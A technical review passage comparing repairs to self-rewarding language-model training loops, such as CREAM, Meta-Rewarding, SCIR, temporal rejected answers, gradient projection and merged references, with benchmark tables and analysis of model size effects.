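Llama-2-7B gained much less. It fell from 49.35% to 48.83% in the first pass and ended at 50.51%. This is 1.16 points above M1, with a chance error of roughly 0.9 points on the difference, so there is little sign that the model improved. CREAM did prevent the nine-point loss this model had under the plain loop. Llama-2-13B did somewhat better, rising from 55.41% to 57.46%.

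The base version of Llama-3-8B had the largest gain, from 34.52% to 42.67%, nearly all of it in the second pass. Its score on OpenBookQA alone rose from 33.4% to 49.0%. The form of its answers had probably lowered its initial scores, so much of the gain could come from learning to state its choice in the expected way, which is useful but different from learning more science or judging answers better.

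Exact match is also the only metric with detailed scores. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o preferred CREAM's answers to those of the plain loop from the same round, which suggests that the advantage isn't only in the form of the answers. They ran neither AlpacaEval nor MT-Bench, so CREAM's gains can't be compared with the 70B model's on the measure that made its result notable.

### Comparison with simpler repairs

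CREAM is one of several ways to lower the model's confidence in its labels, and Wang and colleagues tested most of the obvious alternatives.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, M2 | Llama-3-8B, M3 | Llama-2-7B, M2 | Llama-2-7B, M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 80.99 | 80.71 | 48.00 | 40.08 |
| KL penalty | 81.03 | 81.81 | 48.40 | 48.08 |
| C set by hand | 80.89 | 81.29 | 48.22 | 49.95 |
| DPO loss multiplied by 0.25 | 81.29 | 81.32 | – | – |
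| Ensemble, lowest reward | 80.66 | 80.98 | – | – |
| Ensemble, mean reward | 81.49 | 81.34 | – | – |
| Separate C for each prompt | 81.16 | 82.24 | – | – |
| CREAM | 81.72 | 83.37 | 48.83 | 50.51 |

The "KL penalty" is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, but its formula is simpler. It penalizes the squared difference between the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for the chosen answer and the same ratio for the rejected one. Like smoothing, it discourages large gaps. On Llama-2-7B, it recovered 8.0 of the 10.4 points separating CREAM from the plain loop at M3.

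Wang and colleagues set C by hand, trying values from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2 without comparing rankings, and recovered 9.9 of the 10.4 points. For Llama-2-7B, almost all of the benefit therefore came from smoothing the labels by a constant amount. Measuring consistency added about half a point, which is within chance error.

On Llama-3-8B, the measured C did better than the hand-set one by 0.8 points at M2 and 2.1 points at M3. The M2 difference is hard to explain by the method, because CREAM uses one value of C for the whole round and one of the five hand-set values was probably within about 0.1 of it. The two runs should have been nearly the same, and searching over five values should, if anything, have favoured the hand-set version. A difference of 0.8 points therefore probably includes a good deal of luck. The M3 difference may be more meaningful, because C changed a lot between the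 two passes and a single hand-set value couldn't have followed it. Repeating both runs with several random seeds would be an easy way to settle this.

Multiplying the DPO loss by a constant weight also helps less than CREAM. Wang and colleagues stress that this is a different operation from CREAM's regularization, and a smaller weight doesn't give the loss a finite optimum. They also tried negative weights, which left the model unable to write fluent sentences at M2. Using a negative weight differs from swapping the labels. The loss with swapped labels flattens out once the model has learned the reversed order, whereas the negated loss keeps falling without limit as the chosen answer becomes less likely, even if this destroys the model's language ability.

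For the ensembles, Wang and colleagues trained three copies of the model at different learning rates in each round and ranked answers by the lowest or the mean of their three rewards. Combining the copies helped little, probably because they had the same starting weights and data and so made many of the same mistakes. CREAM also takes less compute, because the previous model already exists and only has to score the answers once more.

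Wang and colleagues also replaced Kendall's τ with other measures of agreement. The average score over the five benchmarks at M3 was 82.1% with Spearman's rank correlation and 81.4% with a measure that checks only whether both models pick the same best and worst answers. CREAM as published scored higher than all of these alternatives at M3 on Llama-3-8B. But all the comparisons use the same test questions, so if they chose the final design after seeing these scores, its lead is somewhat inflated.

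### One average for every pair

CREAM is meant to place less trust in preference pairs that are nearly tied, but it gives every pair the same weight because it averages C over the dataset. A pair that the two models rank in opposite orders counts as much as one on which they fully agree. Wang and colleagues' conference poster therefore inaccurately describes the method as "preventing the model from learning from preference pairs with low consistency". A round with many near-ties reduces the weight on all the labels, including the good ones.

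The version with a separate C for each prompt is much closer to the motivation, and the released code offers it as an option. It scored 82.24% at M3, which beats the plain loop but is more than a point below CREAM. Wang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the noise in a consistency rate estimated from one prompt, and the data support this explanation. In the plain loop's first comparison, C varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.21, while completely unrelated pairs of rankings of five answers would give 0.20. At least in that comparison, the variation between prompts is therefore almost no help in identifying doubtful labels. Ranking more answers per prompt would give a sharper estimate, but nobody seems to have tried it.

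Another set of variants used plain DPO for prompts with a consistency rate above some threshold and smoothed only the rest. Accuracy at M3 rose with the threshold, from 81.34% at a threshold of 0.1 to 82.27% at 0.5 and 83.38% at 0.9, which is level with smoothing everything. This suggests that smoothing doesn't work by singling out doubtful pairs, since leaving the reliable ones alone should then have helped, or at least done no harm.

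In CREAM's own second pass, fewer than 1% of prompts had a consistency rate below 0.6. If the second pass of the variant with a threshold of 0.5 was similar, it was almost entirely plain DPO, yet the final model scored 1.6 points higher than the plain loop's. Much of CREAM's benefit may therefore come from regularizing the first pass, when the labels depend on a reward that reflects little more than a short round of supervised training.

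### The value of C in the first pass

CREAM reports conflicting consistency rates, 0.73 in the main text and 0.39 in the appendix, so it is unclear how strongly it regularized the first round of training. The table shows the appendix's averages for each training step on Llama-3-8B. Its last column adds the gap at which the loss is smallest.

| Training step | Average C | Accuracy after the step | Best gap |
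|---|---|---|---|
| M1 to M2 | 0.39 | 81.72% | −0.45 |
| M2 to M3 | 0.92 | 83.37% | 2.44 |
| M3 to M4 | 0.87 | 83.65% | 1.90 |
| M4 to M5 | 0.89 | 83.08% | 2.09 |
| M5 to M6 | 0.81 | 82.73% | 1.45 |

The conflict matters because at 0.73 the model trains toward its own labels with moderate confidence, while at 0.39 the swapped pairs carry 61% of the weight and the model trains toward the answers it ranked last.

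The lower value is almost certainly the right one for the first step. CREAM and the plain loop share the same M0 and M1, so before preference training the two models' rankings must agree equally often in both methods, and the main text gives 0.39 for the plain loop. The appendix also groups the 9,592 prompts into bands by consistency rate. Nearly half were below 0.4, and the average would be only 0.54 even if every prompt were at the top of its band, so the 0.73 must come from another comparison. Wang and colleagues' code documentation confirms that the first step compares M1 with M0 and scores M0 without a reference model, but it gives no value for C.

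Wang and colleagues call 0.39 acceptable and say that it doesn't lead to heavy reliance on reversed preferences. At the start of training, the slope of the loss is 0.11, compared with −0.5 for plain DPO, so the push is about a fifth as strong but in the opposite direction. The negative τ may also be partly an artifact of ranking M0's answers by raw log-probability. If the code used the value in the table, CREAM's first pass trained the model slightly against its own judgment, for a reason that has little to do with the quality of the labels.

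In the first pass, Llama-3-8B gained 1.5 points with reversed labels, compared with 0.75 in the plain loop, which used the correct label order. If training in either direction helps about equally, the first-round labels can't have contained much information, and the gain must come from chance or from some effect of training that doesn't depend on the labels. Running the first pass with randomly assigned labels would be a simple test.

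The small first step may also explain why consistency then jumped to 0.92. A loss that is smallest at a gap of −0.45 does little to change the model's implicit rewards, so M2 probably ranked answers much as M1 had, which would make consistency high. Wang and colleagues present the high consistency of later rounds as a sign that CREAM makes the rewards more reliable, but consistency would be even higher if the model had learned nothing between rounds.

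### Consistency without accuracy

The more systematic an error is, the less CREAM does to correct it. When two versions of a model share a bias, they agree with each other, so C is high and CREAM behaves almost like the plain loop, even though this is when the labels need the most caution. Smoothing is better suited to random noise, which makes successive rankings disagree.

The published numbers suggest that shared errors are common. If two judges each rank a pair correctly with probability a and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². At 70% accuracy, which no self-rewarding method in *CREAM* clearly exceeded, they would agree on 58% of pairs. Agreement of 92% would require about 96% accuracy. The comparison is rough because accuracy and consistency were measured on different test pairs, but the gap between 58% and 92% is far too large for independent mistakes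 to explain, so M1 and M2 must have made mostly the same ones.

CREAM therefore also remained overconfident by its own standard. If 70% of the labels are right, the best target for P is about 0.7, but from the second pass on, CREAM's target was between 0.81 and 0.92.

Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by computing C from the agreement between M1 and the oracle, while M1 still chose the training pairs. Agreement with an accurate evaluator does measure correctness. With this version, Llama-2-7B averaged 50.2% over the five benchmarks at M2, compared with 48.8% when M0 supplied the second ranking. Llama-3-8B scored about the same either way. Only the weaker model therefore seems to need an outside check, although the method is meant to work without one. The second ranking could also come from another reward signal inside the same model, which might share fewer of its errors.

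The best independent test of CREAM comes from Zhu and colleagues, who ran it on their safety task with unaltered prompts. Their version uses the model's prompted verdicts instead of the implicit reward. Llama-3.2-3B, which had collapsed in the plain loop, collapsed again. Its share of safe answers fell from 88.6% to 56.4% in three rounds, compared with a fall to 45.4% in the plain loop, so CREAM prevented about a quarter of the decline. Its fidelity ended at 56.3%, compared with 44.4% in the plain loop. On MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3-4B was already improving, CREAM made no visible difference. The final score was 69.8% with CREAM and 69.6% without it.

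The prompted judge doesn't obviously explain this failure. Wang and colleagues also combined CREAM with a prompted judge on Llama-3-8B, and the model finished at 80.59%, slightly above its starting point. With the same judge but without CREAM, the model lost three points.

But CREAM is poorly suited to safe-or-unsafe verdicts, because most answers tie. If two judges rate the same three of five answers safe and the other two unsafe, six pairs are concordant and four are tied, so the formula in *CREAM* gives a τ of 0.6 and a C of 0.8. That is the highest C possible with two-way verdicts on five answers. If both judges rate all five answers safe, C is only 0.5, even though they agree completely. Zhu and colleagues don't explain how they handled ties. If they kept the original formula, their version smoothed the labels heavily in every round, and Llama-3.2-3B still lost 32 points.

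## Other repairs to the judge, the pairs and the update

CREAM keeps the judge's ranking and changes only how strongly the model trains on it. Other researchers have tried to improve the judge, build preference pairs with more contrast, or prevent training on answers from disturbing the model's verdicts. Most of them compared their repair with a plain self-rewarding loop on a 7B or 8B model, so readers can see what each one added in its own setting.

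### Training the judge on its own gradings

The plain loop trains the model only on pairs of answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* adds preference pairs made of gradings. For each prompt, the model grades each of seven answers eleven times. The Meta team then takes the answer whose scores vary most and has the same model compare that answer's written gradings two at a time and pick the more accurate one. The team calls the model in this role a meta-judge.

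Because the meta-judge may favor whichever grading comes first, it sees every pair in both orders, and wins from the favored position count for less. If the first position won 60% of all comparisons, a win from there would count 0.4 and a win from the second position 0.6. The team then finds the ratings ε that maximize

Σ B_mn · log σ(ε_m − ε_n)

where B_mn is the weighted number of wins of grading m over grading n. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, used here much as chess federations use it to rate players. The highest-rated grading becomes the chosen one and the lowest-rated the rejected one, unless the chosen one is too long. DPO trains on these pairs together with the ordinary pairs of answers.

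The extra judging takes a lot of compute. Eleven gradings form 55 pairs, so each prompt needs up to 110 comparisons on top of the 77 gradings that the plain loop in this study required.

Both the repaired loop and the baseline use the team's length rule, in which a parameter ρ sets the cutoff for scores that count as near the top. For a prompt with best score S_max and worst score S_min, the cutoff is (1 − ρ)S_max + ρS_min, which is 4.8 when scores range from 3 to 5 and ρ is 0.1. A cruder filter on answers above 2,500 characters lowered the baseline's length-controlled win rate from 34.87% at M4 to 32.90% at M5.

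The table compares the two loops on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Agreement is measured against GPT-4 on the answers that each judge rated best and worst, and ties count as half.

| Model | Win rate, baseline | Win rate, Meta-Rewarding | Agreement, baseline | Agreement, Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 25.47% | 25.47% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| M2 | 26.93% | 27.85% | 55.2% | 60.1% |
| M3 | 30.38% | 32.66% | 54.9% | 61.6% |
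| M4 | 34.87% | 35.45% | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| M5 | 35.49% | 39.44% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

Meta-Rewarding finished 3.95 points ahead, and the chance error on that difference is a little over two points. The team credits the better judge, but the timing doesn't fit that explanation very well. The trained judge's lead was largest at M3, which labeled the data for M4, yet the two models' win rates were almost equal at M4. Most of the final gap opened in the last pass, when the judges supplying the labels differed by only 2.3 points. The team also used a ρ of 0.4 for Meta-Rewarding in that pass and 0.1 for the baseline. This probably matters little, since the baseline reached only 35.83% with ρ at 0.3.

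The result was similar but weaker on other tests. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, Meta-Rewarding scored 27.6% to the baseline's 28.2% at M4 and 29.1% to its 27.3% at M5, with 95% intervals of about two points either way. On MT-Bench, Meta-Rewarding raised the first-turn score from the original Llama model's 8.32 to 8.74 and lost at most 0.1 on the second turn. The baseline gained nothing on the first turn and lost more than 0.2 on the second.

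The team trained the judge only in the first two passes, because the meta-judge soon became unreliable. When two gradings gave different scores, the meta-judge picked the higher one 63% of the time in the first pass and 98% in the second. When the scores were equal, its rate of picking the grading shown first rose from 48% to 88%. A meta-judge like this mostly trains the judge to give higher scores, which fits the rise in scores on a fixed set of answers. Adding a meta-judge therefore doesn't solve the problem of uncorrected errors, because nobody corrects the meta-judge's errors either.

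The team also tried a larger outside judge, the 34-billion-parameter reward model Starling-RM-34B. When it chose the answer pairs, the win rate after one pass was 24.63%, slightly below M1's. The team suspects that this reward model favors long answers. Meta-Rewarding needs no outside reward model during the loop, though its starting judge learned from human rankings and from justifications that a 70B model wrote.

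### Making two rewards agree

The model already contains two rewards, the prompted judge and the implicit reward. Zhou and colleagues' method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), trains the two to agree and uses a preference pair only when they do.

SCIR starts from two randomly selected, unlabeled answers to each prompt. At every training step, the current model uses both methods to decide which answer is better. The prompted judge now compares the two answers directly, and SCIR averages its preference over two wordings of the instructions and both orders of the answers. SCIR takes each preference from the probability of the next token, so the judge doesn't have to write a justification and the computation stays manageable.

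Write P for the probability that the implicit reward gives to the first answer being better, and Q for the prompted judge's probability. If the implicit reward favors one answer with more than 70% confidence, SCIR adds the term

KL(Q‖P) + H(Q)

to the loss, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which is largest at Q = 0.5. SCIR holds P fixed in this term, so that only the less certain reward has to move. It adds the mirror-image term when the prompted judge is confident. Zhou and colleagues include the entropy so that the two rewards don't agree by both settling at 50%.

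The combination does more than bring Q to P. The divergence equals −[Q log P + (1 − Q) log(1 − P)] minus H(Q), so the entropies cancel and leave

−[Q log P + (1 − Q) log(1 − P)]

With P at 0.8, this is 0.50 when Q is also 0.8, but 0.22 when Q is 1. Training therefore pushes the prompted judge past the implicit reward to complete certainty. CREAM instead lowers the model's confidence where its rankings conflict. SCIR's approach should work better when the confident reward is usually right, but it could do more damage when both rewards share a mistake. One such mistake is a shared preference for length, so SCIR also subtracts a length penalty from the judge's score in later passes.

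The agreement filter helps only if both rewards are right more often than chance. If they make independent mistakes and are right on 70% and 60% of pairs, they agree on 54% of pairs and are right on 78% of those. If the weaker one is guessing, they agree on half the pairs and are right on 70% of those, no better than the stronger one alone. Mistral-7B's prompted judge was close to guessing in the plain loop, so filtering with it would have achieved little.

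Even so, SCIR produced the largest gain over a plain loop among the repairs with AlpacaEval results. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Starting model | Labels | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | prompted judge | 10.65% | 12.58% | 11.37% | 10.74% |
| Mistral-7B | implicit reward | 10.66% | 10.43% | 12.52% | 14.15% |
| Mistral-7B | outside reward model | 10.18% | 12.09% | 14.09% | 15.91% |
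| Mistral-7B | SCIR | 10.81% | 14.51% | 18.49% | 24.92% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | prompted judge | 23.52% | 26.74% | 24.82% | 24.01% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SCIR | 22.06% | 28.81% | 34.83% | 35.02% |

On Mistral-7B, SCIR finished nine points above a run whose labels came from Skywork-Reward-8B, a strong outside reward model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the outside model did worse because its training data didn't resemble Mistral's answers. That may be part of the reason, but SCIR also updates its labels during training and corrects for length, so the comparison doesn't show that Mistral had become a better judge than Skywork.

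The plain baseline is also weak, because it scores answers one at a time, while SCIR compares them in pairs and averages over four prompts. Zhou and colleagues don't report a plain loop with this better prompting, which might have closed much of the gap by itself.

They removed parts of SCIR one at a time, but only in the last pass on Mistral-7B, starting from the M3 that the full method had produced. The win rate was 24.92% with the full method and between 22.43% and 23.84% with one part removed. Removing the filter lowered it most, followed closely by removing the agreement loss. These differences are about the size of the chance error. The two Instruct runs started 1.5 points apart, although they should have started from the same model. Every reduced version still gained at least 3.9 points in that pass, so no single part was essential by then.

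With SCIR, the Instruct model's answers became 37% longer, compared with 85% in the plain loop. That model's win rate barely moved in the last pass, so it may have been near its limit. The base model's answers doubled in length, growing more than in the plain loop, but its length-controlled win rate also rose. Accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K hardly changed. SCIR uses no outside labels during the loop, though the starting model had trained on 2,000 judging examples.

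DICE, a method by Chen and colleagues (2025), drops the prompted judge and ranks answers by the implicit reward. It corrects the ranking for length and mixes earlier preference data into each new round. Scoring takes little compute because the model only calculates the probability of each answer, without writing an evaluation.

The length correction addresses a problem seen in the implicit-reward run on Mistral-7B, which had no such correction and whose answers grew from 952 to 1,390 characters. Replaying old data keeps some of the labels fixed, so one bad round can't replace the whole training signal. But if people or a stronger model supplied those labels, replaying them also keeps outside supervision in training, and a gain from DICE would be weaker evidence for self-rewarding than the same gain from SCIR.

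### Taking the rejected answers from an older model

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, by Wang and colleagues, a different group from *CREAM*'s, keeps the same judge but changes the answers it compares. A model's best and worst answers become more alike as training goes on, so the method takes the worse answers from an earlier version of the model and the better ones from a later version.

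In each pass, the current model and M1 both write seven answers to every prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model, which writes seven more answers to each prompt. If the current model scores one of these above its own best answer, the new answer replaces it as the chosen one. Wang and colleagues then discard the temporary model and train the current model on the improved pairs.

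The older answers also make the labels less dependent on the judge. If the loop has worked so far, an answer from M1 is probably worse than one from M3, even when the judge gives them similar scores. But if the model has got worse since M1, using M1's answers as the rejected ones could train it away from answers better than its own. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would fail if self-rewarding brought no improvement. The method would therefore be risky in a run like Llama-3.2-3B's on the safety task.

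On Llama-3.1-8B, the method raised the length-controlled win rate from 8.73% to 27.94% in two passes, while the plain loop reached 19.92% in four. The raw win rates were 29.44% and 19.69%, respectively. On Arena-Hard, the repaired model scored 14.6%, compared with 9.4% for the best round of the plain loop. GPT-4o judged both benchmarks and also graded the seed data for the judge, so both the repaired model and the baseline may have learned some of GPT-4o's preferences before the loop began.

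Wang and colleagues compare two passes of the repaired loop with four of the plain loop because each repaired pass includes two rounds of DPO. This equalizes the number of training runs but not the number of answers generated. The repaired loop needs 21 answers per prompt in each pass, or 42 over two passes, while the plain loop needs 28 over four. However, the repaired loop uses half as many prompts.

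Most of the gain seems to come from the old answers. A version without the temporary model also ran for four passes, with these length-controlled win rates:

| Rounds of DPO | Plain loop | Old answers only | Old answers and temporary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29% | 14.35% | – |
| 2 | 17.00% | 20.96% | 20.48% or 24.08% |
| 3 | 17.54% | 24.75% | – |
| 4 | 19.92% | 25.73% | 27.94% |

The paper gives two different values for the full method's first pass, although the raw win rate is 19.07% in both places. With the lower value, training a temporary model was no better than running another ordinary pass. By the end, using old answers alone had added 5.8 points to the plain loop, and the temporary model added another 2.2, which could be due to chance. The two versions' raw win rates were almost equal, at 29.06% and 29.44%.

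In the first pass, the current model is M1, so the "older" answers come from the same model and only give the judge more candidates for the rejected answer. That would explain why this version was only a point ahead after one round of DPO and why its lead grew once the current model differed from M1.

The gains were smaller on tests unrelated to the training prompts. The repaired loop raised GSM8K accuracy from 53.0% to 56.3%, while the plain loop reached 55.0%. On TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, the repaired loop raised the score from 50.5% to 54.4%, while the plain loop's best round reached 51.9%. The repaired loop also stayed ahead when the outside judge AutoJ scored the answers for both methods. This suggests that contrast between answers is a separate problem from judge quality.

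### Shielding the verdicts from training

Freezing the judge prevents the writer's training from damaging it, but also prevents it from improving. Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise called Projection Decoupling Defense, which halves the part of each weight update that would change the judge's verdicts and leaves the rest of the update unchanged.

Before training begins, they take 16 prompts and one answer to each from the starting model. These are the probes. The judge's verdict score on a probe is the log-probability of "safe" minus that of "unsafe". At the start of each round, Zhu and colleagues compute the gradient of each score, which shows how a small change in the weights would move it. The 16 gradients span a small subspace of the model's billions of dimensions. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning this subspace, then QQᵀΔ is the part of an update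 Δ that lies within it. The method replaces the update with

Δ′ = Δ − αQQᵀΔ

and sets α to 0.5. To a first approximation, the verdict scores on the probes then move half as far as they would have, while any part of the update outside the subspace survives in full.

Suppose a model has two weights and one probe, whose score depends only on the first weight. An update of (4, 3) becomes (2, 3), so the writer keeps half of the first change and all of the second. Real updates are harder to separate, because a step can alter the judge's verdicts on other answers without changing the 16 probe scores much. The approximation also gets worse as the weights move during the round.

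On unaltered prompts, the method made the most difference to Llama-3.2-3B. After three passes, 84.4% of the model's answers were safe and its fidelity was 67.9%, compared with 45.4% and 44.4% in the plain loop. Before training, the figures were 88.6% and 71.8%, so the method avoided about nine-tenths of the loss but still left the model worse than it started. This is to be expected, because the method preserves the judge without correcting it, and this judge was too inaccurate from the start.

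The other three models did well in the plain loop, and the repair lowered their final scores by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, to 91.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, 89.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 96.4% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen-2.5-7B improved more slowly with the repair, gaining 0.8 points in the first pass instead of 2.2, but had nearly caught up by the third.

The method uses no outside labels, so it can remove useful changes to the judge along with harmful ones. When Zhu and colleagues checked afterwards with labels from GPT-5, they found that about 45% of what the method removed in the last pass on Llama-3.1-8B (measured by squared size) would have improved the judge and 40% would have harmed it, with the rest unclear. Stronger protection therefore gives up more improvement when the loop is working. With α at 1, the model finished at 90.5%, less than a point above its start.

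Smaller updates alone might have prevented the collapse of Llama-3.2-3B, but Zhu and colleagues tested this explanation only on other models. On Llama-3.1-8B with unaltered prompts, the plain loop was already improving, so there was no collapse to prevent. With manipulated prompts, the plain loop ended at 74.5% safe answers and the repaired one at 85.2%. Shrinking every update to the same size as in the repaired run, without changing its direction, gave 79.4%, so nearly half the benefit in that setting came from smaller updates. On Qwen-2.5-7B, again with manipulated prompts, the direction mattered more, with 81.7% for the repair and 67.3% for smaller updates alone.

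The probes add little computation. With 16 probes, a round on Llama-3.1-8B took 2.4% longer and needed 4.2 GB more graphics memory and about 13 GB more ordinary memory. The probes should come from the task being trained. In the runs with manipulated prompts, safety probes added 10.7 points on the safety task but only 2.8 on MMLU-Pro. Zhu and colleagues also mention Co-rewarding (2026), a method for training models to reason. One version takes its rewards from a slowly updated teacher, which is another way to keep a judge from changing quickly.

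### Averaging the reference model

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, change the reference model instead. Repeated DPO normally takes the previous round's model as the reference, so a bad round also distorts the point from which the next one measures its progress. Fu and Xue use a weighted average of the parameters of all models so far:

θ* = Σ α_t θ_t, with every α_t at least 0 and Σ α_t = 1

The old models stay fixed, and only the weights α_t are fitted, so that the merged model gives higher probability to chosen answers than to rejected ones. An entropy term discourages putting all the weight on one model. Removing this term lowered the final win rate from 68.4% to 63.0%.

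Fu and Xue start from human comparisons and use an outside reward model, UltraRM-13B, to score the answers in later rounds, so their experiment isn't self-rewarding. They then swap a random share of the labels. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred Llama-3.2-3B's answers after each round of DPO over the supervised model's answers.

| Labels swapped | Ordinary DPO, rounds 1 to 3 | Merged reference, rounds 1 to 3 |
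|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2%, 62.0%, 63.9% | 58.2%, 66.1%, 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8%, 61.5%, 59.7% | 56.8%, 62.9%, 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0%, 55.4%, 53.2% | 53.0%, 57.4%, 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6%, 50.1%, 49.0% | 50.6%, 51.3%, 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2%, 46.7%, 42.8% | 49.2%, 48.5%, 46.4% |

In the last round, the merged reference helped at every noise level, even when no labels were swapped. So either it does more than protect against noise, or UltraRM's own errors were already causing harm. With 10% of the labels swapped, a plain average of the old models reached 63.7%, so choosing the weights mattered. rDPO, a version of the loss that corrects for a known rate of wrong labels, reached 65.9%, but nobody knows that rate in a self-rewarding loop.

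Ordinary DPO left Llama-3.2-3B slightly better than its supervised starting checkpoint, even with 30% of the labels swapped. The same base model collapsed on the safety task when it supplied its own labels. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but random errors would be expected to do only mild damage when they can't feed back into the judge.

It is uncertain whether merging would help a self-rewarding model. The merging weights depend on the preference labels, so a biased judge would give more weight to old models that share its bias. If the loop uses the implicit reward, changing the reference also changes the judge. With a prompted judge, a better reference could limit how far the model drifts, but it wouldn't correct any labels.

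### Higher peaks and slower declines

The best models from Meta-Rewarding, SCIR and Temporal Self-Rewarding scored higher than any round of the loop these methods were meant to improve. The margin was 4 points for Meta-Rewarding, 8 for Temporal Self-Rewarding, and 8 and 12 for SCIR on its two Mistral models. TPMM-DPO also raised the peak score of repeated DPO with outside labels. The projection method mainly slowed the decline of a model that wasn't improving, and it slightly lowered the peak of models that were. CREAM raised the peak and delayed the decline much longer on Llama-3-8B, but it only reduced the loss for Llama-3.2-3B on the safety task.

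It is less clear whether the methods with higher peaks prevent a decline. They ran for only two to four passes, and in *CREAM* the plain loop's steepest losses on Llama-3-8B came in the fourth and fifth. They also started from loops that did not get worse over the whole run, so they could still fail on a loop that does, even if they improved these a good deal.

The sizes of the gains can't be used to rank the methods either, because the models started with length-controlled win rates between 9% and 25%, different versions of GPT-4 judged them, and only the Meta team gave its baseline a length rule. That baseline was the strongest, which may be why Meta-Rewarding has the smallest gain.

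Researchers have rarely compared these repairs on one setup. Zhu and colleagues tested CREAM and their own projection method on Llama-3.2-3B with unaltered prompts, and the model ended with 56.4% safe answers under CREAM and 84.4% under projection. Scores out of five might have narrowed that gap, because CREAM is poorly suited to two-way verdicts. When Zhu and colleagues manipulated the prompts, adding projection to CREAM raised the final share of safe answers by 1.6 to 24.7 points. Combining projection with a method that improves the pairs would be a natural next test, because old rejected answers restore contrast but don't protect the judge.

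| Repair | Failure it addresses | Added cost | Outside supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Rewarding | judge doesn't improve; answers grow longer | up to 110 comparisons of gradings per prompt in two passes | human rankings and a 70B model's justifications in the judge's seed data |
| SCIR | the model's two rewards disagree | both rewards computed at every training step, with four judging prompts | judging examples in the seed data; no outside labels in the loop |
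| DICE | unreliable prompted judge; length bias; drift between rounds | storing and replaying old pairs; no written gradings | whatever labels the replayed data contain |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding | chosen and rejected answers become alike | three times as many answers and two rounds of DPO per pass | GPT-4o's gradings in the judge's seed data |
| Projection | training on answers damages the judge | 2.4% more time; about 17 GB more memory in total | none |
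| TPMM-DPO | errors build up in the reference model | storing old models and fitting their weights | human comparisons, then UltraRM-13B's scores for every pair |

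## Model size, starting quality and theory

None of the repairs shows whether the 70B result required a model that large. The idea that self-rewarding training works only above some threshold has three possible meanings, which lead to different predictions.

The claim that self-rewarding training fails in small models could mean that it requires a minimum number of parameters. Every model below the minimum should then fail, even with better labels. Llama-2-7B contradicts this strict version, since it gained ten points with an oracle judge. A looser version holds that small models fail because they grade badly, but then the limit is grading quality, which size only roughly predicts.

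It could also mean a minimum judge accuracy. In that case, a model of any size should improve once enough of its labels are right, and even a 70B model should get worse if too many are wrong. The label-flipping runs fit this prediction, with a break-even fidelity of about 80% on the safety task, but they cover only two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

It could also mean a minimum lead of judging over answering, so that the answers a model approves of are better than its average answer. High judge accuracy doesn't guarantee this lead. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and its judge accepts 80% of answers, whether they are right or wrong. The judge's verdicts are correct 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), but the accepted answers are still only 90% correct, so the model can learn nothing from them. Suppose another model answers 40% of questions correctly,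 and its judge accepts 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct only 70% of the time, but 61% of the accepted answers are right, 21 points above the model's average. If success depends on this lead, the same model could succeed on one task and fail on another, and its gains should fade as its answering improves relative to its judging.

### One recipe at several sizes

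*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* has the most direct comparison of model sizes. Wang and colleagues ran the plain self-rewarding loop on three Llama models, with the same seed data and number of passes, and on two 7B models from other families. They started from pretrained models and did the supervised training themselves. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the change on the harder questions of Arena-Hard.

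| Model | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | Arena-Hard, M1 to M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.99% | 3.93% | 2.74% | 2.57% | 3.37% | 1.2% to 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.73% | 13.29% | 17.00% | 17.54% | 19.92% | 6.3% to 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19.96% | 29.42% | 33.51% | 33.14% | 35.57% | 13.0% to 38.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 11.45% | 19.82% | 21.66% | 20.24% | 21.53% | 12.7% to 21.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.72% | 17.98% | 18.97% | 26.15% | 25.48% | 6.3% to 12.8% |

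The 3B model's net gain on AlpacaEval was only 0.38 points, well within chance error, but the model didn't collapse, whereas Llama-3.2-3B did on the safety task. The 3B model's low starting score doesn't explain its lack of progress. Over four passes, the 8B model multiplied its odds of winning by 2.6 and the 70B model by 2.2. Multiplying the 3B model's odds by 2.6 would have raised its win rate to 7.4%, a gain clearly detectable on 805 prompts.

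The 8B Llama model and the 70B model made similar progress on AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard the 70B model's score tripled while the 8B model gained only 2.5 points. Size can't fully explain this difference, because Qwen-2.5-7B gained 8.8 points on Arena-Hard with slightly fewer parameters than the 8B model.

Wang and colleagues don't report judge accuracy for any of these models, so it's unclear whether the 3B model failed because of its size or its grading. They used an outside judge, AutoJ, only on Llama-3.1-8B, though testing it on the 3B model would have been informative. They also list a single set of learning rates, and small models often need higher rates than large ones, so the 3B model may have learned too little. Their repaired loop didn't help the 3B model much. After two passes its raw win rate was 8.20%, but its length-controlled rate was only 3.41%, so most of the apparent gain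 probably came from longer answers.

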